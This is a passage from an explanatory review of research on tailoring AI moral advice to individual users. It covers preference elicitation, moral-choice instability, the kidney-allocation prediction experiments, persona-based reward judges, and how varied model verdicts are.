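Generating the pool then takes most of the time, roughly 11 seconds for 64 long answers. To avoid this delay, the team also used the ranker to steer a single answer as the generator wrote it. When no next token is clearly the most likely, the software raises the scores of tokens that would increase the ranker's score. On most datasets, this helped about as much as choosing from two to four candidates.

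### Did the ranker use the user's history?

A test in the paper's appendix suggests that the ranker's advantage doesn't come from recognising what a particular user would have written, as the team claims. When the team gave the ranker another person's data instead of the user's own on the three recommendation datasets, the average ROUGE-L score changed by at most 0.0008, while the ranker's lead over the best general reward model was as large as 0.048. Reward models fitted separately to each user's past choices behaved the same way.

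Ma and colleagues explain that all 64 candidates were already personalized before selection because the generator's prompt included the user's history. The ranker then had to find the candidate closest to the reference, and it seems to have done this by learning what references in each dataset look like. IBM's aggregator may have gained its lead through the same kind of imitation. There is no swap test for the other six datasets. Users with longer histories got better matches on tweets and paper titles, but a longer history also improves the generator's prompt.

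The two experiments suggest that more candidates help only if the selector chooses according to what the user wants. For simulated diners, five questions about random pairs gave a win rate of 87% when choosing from 20 candidates but only 72% from 1,000, since a rough estimate of someone's taste has more chances to go wrong in a larger pool. Information about the user can enter when the candidates are generated or when one is selected. UserAlign collects it by asking the user questions during selection, while in the ranking experiment almost all of it seems to have come through the prompt.

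### Moral views are less settled than tastes

UserAlign's shortcut depends on users choosing consistently. Pădurean and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that people have clear and stable preferences in a short session about one task. That is plausible for choosing dinner, but they didn't check it by asking anyone the same question twice.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated some pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. People almost never changed their answer on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but on controversial pairs, 10–18% of their answers went against their own usual choice. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found rates of 6–20% among 404 people, who changed their answers more often on harder pairs.

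Such rates would hurt a method that cannot correct for a slip. If 10% of a person's choices depart from their usual view, ten choices will all be free of slips only 35% of the time. At 18%, this falls to 14%. Some slips do no damage, but UserAlign's later questions are probably the hardest, because by then both candidates fit all the user's earlier choices.

A changed answer isn't always a mistake. People may form a view on an unfamiliar dilemma while they answer questions about it, in which case their later choices are the better guide. Others get tired and start to consider only one factor. The 2025 study couldn't distinguish these cases using the choices alone, but it found that models trained to predict each person's choices had error rates up to 16 points higher for people with the least stable choices than for those with the most stable.

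In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated how changes of mind and noisy answers affect methods that use earlier answers to choose the next question. One method, like UserAlign, uses each answer to narrow down the possible weights. It beat random questions as long as the simulated person was consistent. After a sudden change of mind, with ten features to weigh, it did no better than random questions and sometimes worse. It also lost its advantage when the answers were very noisy. A second method, which tracks the uncertainty in its estimate of the person's preferences, handled noise better and, when there were only five features, also handled changes of mind better.

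When the simulated people followed if-then rules instead of adding up weights, clever questions gave little or no advantage. Many moral views are rules of this kind, such as "keep a friend's secret unless someone is in danger". A weighted sum can't express that rule unless one of the features already combines secrecy and danger.

### The cost of asking, and what to measure

Ten questions about dinner take a few minutes because each suggestion is a single sentence, but moral advice is longer. If each comparison adds one new 150-word answer, ten comparisons require reading eleven answers, which takes about seven minutes. The ComVas user whose girlfriend was threatening suicide could not have spent that long choosing between drafts. UserAlign also starts from scratch with every question, so a user who asked another one the next day would have to go through the comparisons again.

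Features that score answers on moral values, like the ratings that Adams and colleagues collect, would help with this. The general-purpose features in the food test mostly capture topic and wording, so two pieces of advice that differ by one "not" could end up very close together. The model can't predict a strong preference between answers that close. With weights of length 3, for example, the strongest preference it can predict between two candidates at a distance of 0.1 is 57% to 43%. With moral scores as features, the weights would form a moral profile that the system could learn once, reuse for later questions, and show to the user to correct.

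The ranker has a different problem, which is how it was measured. Its largest lead over a general reward model, 0.048 of ROUGE-L, amounts to about one more shared word when the answer and the reference each have twenty words. ROUGE-L is a fair test for headlines and tweets, where personal style is mostly wording. For moral advice, as described earlier, an answer with the opposite verdict can score well. The ranker also beat the reward models on BLEU, which has the same weakness.

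The training method would accept any number as a label, so researchers could replace ROUGE-L with a rating of whether the user agrees with each candidate's verdict. They would need those ratings from many users on the same questions. They would also have to leave the user's views out of the generator's prompt, so that they could swap users to test whether the selector had learned anything about each person.

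## Whether a person's moral choices can be inferred from a few examples

A system that fits answers to a person's morals has to learn those morals from the little the person tells it, and it needs candidate answers that differ morally. Studies of kidney allocation, everyday quarrels and chatbot ratings have tested both requirements. Language models learned little about a person from examples, even when the examples contained enough to learn from. Repeated answers from one model tended to reach the same verdict.

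### Twenty kidney decisions per person

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reuses the choices of 132 people from an earlier experiment. Each person saw 40 pairs of patients and decided which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. The descriptions gave each patient's age, number of dependent children and drinks per day before the diagnosis. In one version people had to pick a patient, and in another they could also flip a coin.

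The researchers showed a language model 20 of a person's choices and asked it to predict the other 20 as if it were that person. For each person, they also fitted a decision tree and a small neural network to the same 20 choices. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, where "before" means the language model saw no examples.

| Predictor | Two options, before | Two options, after | With coin flip, before | With coin flip, after |
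|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.2 | 64.1 | 51.6 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.3 | 57.5 | 45.9 | 48.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5 | 64.2 | 47.2 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 57.2 | 47.5 | 44.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.5 | 51.0 | 40.6 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.2 | 58.0 | 44.5 | 47.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9 | 54.4 | 48.2 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9 | 61.0 | 46.6 | 47.4 |
| Decision tree | n/a | 76.6 | n/a | 71.1 |
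| Small neural network | n/a | 82.4 | n/a | 76.1 |

With two options, the examples helped four models and hurt the other four, and the average change was close to zero. With the coin flip, the average gain was 1.3 points. The small network had no information about the person except those 20 choices, yet it beat every language model by at least 18 points. Its score may have been close to the best possible, because people often change their answer when they see the same hard kidney pair again.

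The network's advantage probably comes from doing statistics. Using 20 rows of numbers to estimate how someone weighs age against drinking is a small fitting problem. A language model has to approximate the solution as it reads the rows, and its own bias about who deserves the kidney may skew the estimate.

### How much of the accuracy is personal

A predictor could score well here just by picking the patient most people choose, such as the younger one. A separate experiment in the same study gives a rough check on this. Dickerson and colleagues pooled 30 choices from each of the 132 people, fitted one network and one tree to the pooled data, and used them to predict each person's remaining ten choices. Both predictors gave everyone the same answer for the same pair of patients.

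| Predictor | Two options | With coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| Network fitted to everyone | 76.6% | 66.6% |
| Network fitted to each person | 82.4% | 76.1% |
| Tree fitted to everyone | 77.6% | 64.4% |
| Tree fitted to each person | 76.6% | 71.1% |

Most of the accuracy therefore comes from what people have in common. When there were two options, a person's own choices added about 6 points for the network and nothing for the tree. When people could flip a coin, they added 7 to 10 points. The gain was probably larger with the coin because how often a person uses it is easy to learn from 20 examples. The comparison is approximate because the number of predicted choices differed between the two experiments.

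Without examples, the language models scored 54–64% on two-option questions, well below the pooled predictors, so they hadn't captured even the common preferences. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, tended to favour patients with fewer dependants when nothing else differed, unlike most people.

Fine-tuning on the 3,960 pooled choices partly fixed this, raising Qwen3 14B from 58.0% to 76.7%, level with the simple pooled predictors. But the model learned the group's overall preferences rather than any one person's. More than 60% of the fine-tuned models' coin flips also came on choices where the person had been decisive.

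A designer could adopt the part of this experiment that worked by fitting a small predictor to each user and using the language model only to describe the options. Kidney patients are already described in numbers, but moral advice would need something like Adams and colleagues' ratings. Fitting a predictor to six values would also probably take more examples than fitting one to three patient facts did.

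### Stating values or showing examples

Asking people to state their values avoids the need to infer them from examples. *Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024) compared the two approaches on 1,730 invented dilemmas, each offering two actions that reflect conflicting values. In one, a woman discovers that her brother is cheating on his wife and must choose between honesty and loyalty. The researchers recorded each model's choice, then told it to favour the other value, and counted how often it switched.

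When the prompt plainly stated a preference, such as "truth is more important than loyalty", the five best models switched their answers in 71–85% of cases. When the prompt instead contained solved examples that consistently favoured one value, the three best models switched in only 40–44%. A single example had little effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched in 14% of cases with one example and 44% at its best, but for most models ten examples were hardly better than five.

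This result shows that models can follow a stated priority, but it didn't involve any real person's morals. Someone who says that loyalty comes first may still want the brother exposed. Two results with real people suggest that written descriptions carry useful information. In *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025), a study of moral reasoning in six languages, models performed much better when the prompt included the person's moral values or a description of them. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) found that a short written profile, which a model infers from someone's ratings, keeps at least 70% of the useful information in those ratings and contains more useful information than the person's demographics.

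### A persona written from past comparisons

SynthesizeMe combines the two routes by turning a user's past choices into a written description. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, start from pairs of chatbot answers for which they know the user's favourite. The method has three steps:

1. A model guesses which answer the user preferred and explains why. The software throws away explanations that led to a wrong guess. It repeats this ten times on random subsets of the user's choices, and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts other choices by the same user.
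2. The model condenses the surviving explanations into a *persona*, a short description of what this user likes.
3. With the persona in the prompt, the software repeats the first step to find the most informative past choices to show as examples.

The persona and the examples then go into the prompt of a language model that judges new answers for that user. Checking explanations against held-out choices matters because a choice, like a PRISM rating, doesn't show the person's reason for it.

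The team tested the method on 723 participants in PRISM and 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Guessing would score 50%, and all the scores are low because the team kept only the comparisons on which five AI judges disagreed.

| What the judge had | Arena, Llama 8B | Arena, Llama 70B | PRISM, Llama 8B | PRISM, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
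| Nothing about the user | 53.7% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Persona only | 57.4% | 53.7% | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected examples only | 55.1% | 62.0% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 57.9% | 62.0% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| No user information, but fine-tuned on many users' choices | 68.3% | 71.5% | 64.3% | 63.5% |

For the larger model, the examples produced the whole gain of 5 points on Arena and 3 on PRISM, and the persona alone did slightly worse than no information. The persona was more useful to the 8-billion-parameter model, which scored highest (61.6% on Arena and 55.2% on PRISM) when it wrote its personas with instructions tuned on the larger model. The margins of error are about 4 points on Arena and 1.2 on PRISM, so several of the differences could be due to chance.

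Unlike the kidney study, this one found that examples helped. Its software chose examples by how well they predicted the user's other choices, and attached an explanation to each. Accuracy also improved with more choices. On Arena, it rose by about 0.8 points with each extra comparison, and five comparisons were enough to beat the judge that had no information about the user.

The reward model in the last row learned from many people's choices and had no information about the individual, yet it beat every personalised judge by a wide margin. Adding personas to its training and prompts changed its score by about a point or less in most cases, well within the margin of error. As with the kidney choices, information about people in general was more useful than information about the individual.

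Ryan and colleagues tested whether personas were specific to the people they described. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona strongly matched that statement. For the 70-billion-parameter model, 56% of personas matched the right person's statement and about 47% matched a randomly chosen person's. The personas do contain something personal, but much of their content would also fit a stranger.

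### Models repeat one verdict where people split

The other assumption is that a model's answers vary morally. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, measured this on 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They rewrote the posts to disguise their origin, in case the models had memorised the replies. The dataset has about 32 human verdicts per dilemma, and the researchers asked each model for as many verdicts as people had given. The gap for dilemma $i$ is

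$$\Delta_i = \left|P_i^{\text{human}} - P_i^{\text{model}}\right|$$

where each $P_i$ is the share of verdicts that call the behaviour acceptable. If 55% of people find an action acceptable and a model approves of it every time, the gap is 45 points.

The average gap was about 25 points for GPT models and 28 for Claude models. The gap was small where nearly everyone agreed but rose to about 34 points for the GPT models where people split almost evenly.

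Part of that rise comes from how the gap is calculated. The dilemmas are spread evenly from near-even splits to near-unanimity, so a machine that always gave the majority's verdict would have an average gap of about 25 points, and its gap would also grow as people disagreed more. The result is therefore better evidence of how rarely models change their verdict than of how well they handle hard questions.

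The kidney study found a disagreement that this arithmetic can't explain. When one patient was clearly the better choice, more than 90% of people picked that patient, and so did the models. On contested pairs, most models often sided with the minority. The models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add, while people gave more to time on the waiting list.

Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons people and models gave for their verdicts. They used a model to extract the values each verdict appealed to, and grouped them into 60 categories. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' value mentions and 35.2% of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Some of this difference arises because each human reason came from a different person.

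### Steering with sampled value profiles

To close the gap, Russo and colleagues built *Dynamic Moral Profiling*, which gives the model a different set of values each time it answers. They first counted how often people mentioned each of the 60 values, which gives a list of overall frequencies $G_0$. They then estimated a separate list $G_t$ for each topic $t$, such as family or money, using

$$G_t \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha G_0)$$

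A Dirichlet distribution generates lists of proportions that add up to 1. The number $\alpha$, which the team set to 10, controls how closely a topic's list follows the overall one. For each answer, the software draws a few values from the topic's list and gives them weights. A draw for a question about paying a brother's tuition might be care 0.5, responsibility 0.3 and autonomy 0.2. The model must use these weighted values to reach its verdict, and the next answer gets a new draw.

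The baseline, a council of ten models that took turns answering, had an average gap of 22 points. Profiling cut this to 8. On 300 dilemmas that the team had not used to build the list of values, the gap fell from 24 points to 11. The top ten values' share of mentions fell from 81.6% to 51.3%.

The most striking improvement was where people were most divided. The gap there fell from 31 points to 5, but flipping a fair coin for every verdict would also come within about 10 points. Coin flips would do badly where people agree, however, so the low overall gap shows that the profiles pushed verdicts in sensible directions.

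Profiles built from the six moral foundations did not improve on the existing baselines. Russo and colleagues think the foundations are too broad to guide a verdict. "Care", for example, can support either paying the brother's tuition or saving the money for one's own children. The same problem may affect the systems described earlier, nearly all of which describe a user or an answer with five or six numbers of this kind.

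These profiles describe what commenters say about a topic, not what any one user believes. The method could serve an individual if that person's own weights replaced the topic's, but the team didn't test this. They also combined several profiled answers into one that covers a range of views. In a study with 100 participants, people preferred the combined answer 51.6% of the time. Participants found it more pluralistic than the ordinary answer and about as clear and useful, but they weren't asked whether it fitted their own morals.

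### How alike repeated answers are

Dickerson and colleagues tested whether repeated samples from one model can stand in for different people. On 14 kidney pairs, 17.3% of people's choices went against the majority. The researchers also asked eight models 60 times each at a temperature of 1, and between 0.2% and 6.2% of each model's answers went against its usual choice. They conclude that randomness in one model's answers does not approximate the variety among people.

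If 3% of a model's answers give the less common verdict, a pool of eight candidate answers has about a 22% chance of containing at least one such answer. At the human rate of 17%, the chance would be about 77%.

Raising the temperature further did little. At a temperature of 2, GPT-4o still made the same choice in all ten runs on 12 of the 14 pairs. In the 2025 preprint of the Reddit study, Russo and colleagues report that going from 0 to 1 did narrow the gap between every model and people, by 3 to 12 points, but every model was still at least 22 points away on average.

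Using several models may add less variety than one would hope. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models open-ended questions and collected 50 answers to each question from each model. For each question, they picked the 50 most similar answers. If every model had its own style and ideas, these would all come from one model, but on average they came from about eight.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes how much such similarity proves. Jiang and colleagues counted two answers as converging if their similarity score was above 0.8, and compared them with answers to unrelated questions, which naturally score near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, and found that 20–32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs of answers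 in general did so two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. The objection matters even more for moral questions, because similarity scores are bad at telling opposite verdicts apart.

When asked for a metaphor about time, 15 newer models compared it to a river in 80.5% of 750 answers. The rest used dozens of other images. Many of the rare images came from answers that listed several metaphors, and among answers that gave only one, 85% used the river. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so answers to moral questions could well be more varied.

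Tuning models to be helpful doesn't seem to be the main cause of narrow moral reasoning. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) reports that for most models the variety of value-laden arguments stayed about the same or fell slightly after this tuning.

### Widening the pool

A narrow pool also hinders the first step, learning what the user wants. If someone struggling with a loss would like an answer that draws on their faith, but every candidate is secular, their choices can't reveal that preference. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the five-country survey, showed that this problem occurs in practice. They tried four standard methods of training a model towards each of four kinds of values, such as traditional ones. The methods struggled when they used PRISM's answers, which were sampled independently from 21 models. All four improved substantially when the answers came instead from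 one model prompted for diverse values.

Slanina's profiles and most of the users in the SynthesizeMe test also come from PRISM, so the personal effects in those studies may be weak partly because of the answers people had to choose between.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied without retraining. Dynamic Moral Profiling goes further by naming the values each candidate answer should be based on. Community models and role instructions can also produce different standpoints. Mixing ordinary models seems to be the weakest option, since the ten-model council's gap with people was only 3 points smaller than that of the GPT models.

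The language of the question can also affect a model's answers. Zhang and colleagues found that some models gave more traditional and security-minded answers in Hindi. A system could write candidate answers in several languages and translate them, though no one tried this in these studies.

### What newer models change

Newer models may be better at learning from examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most recent model in the kidney prediction test, improved the most when given a person's choices (5.8 points with two options and 7.1 with the coin flip), but it was still at least 18 points behind the small network. Much stronger models have appeared since, and one that can write and run code could fit such a network on its own.

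The evidence from chatbot ratings is less encouraging. On Arena, judges with no information about the user scored 56.7% with Llama 3.3 70B and 68.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On PRISM, where people talked about values and contested topics, the same two models scored only 54.4% and 56.5%. Adding personas and examples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 1.3 points on PRISM and lowered it by 1.8 on Arena. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google may have tuned the model on Arena's public data, which would leave little for a persona to add.

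*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that, for all the major developers, larger and more capable models differed more from a human baseline in how they weighted the moral foundations. The study used few questions and a single human sample, so the trend needs confirming. If it holds, a more capable model's default answer would suit many users less well, and the system would depend more on asking for varied candidate answers and on knowing the user.
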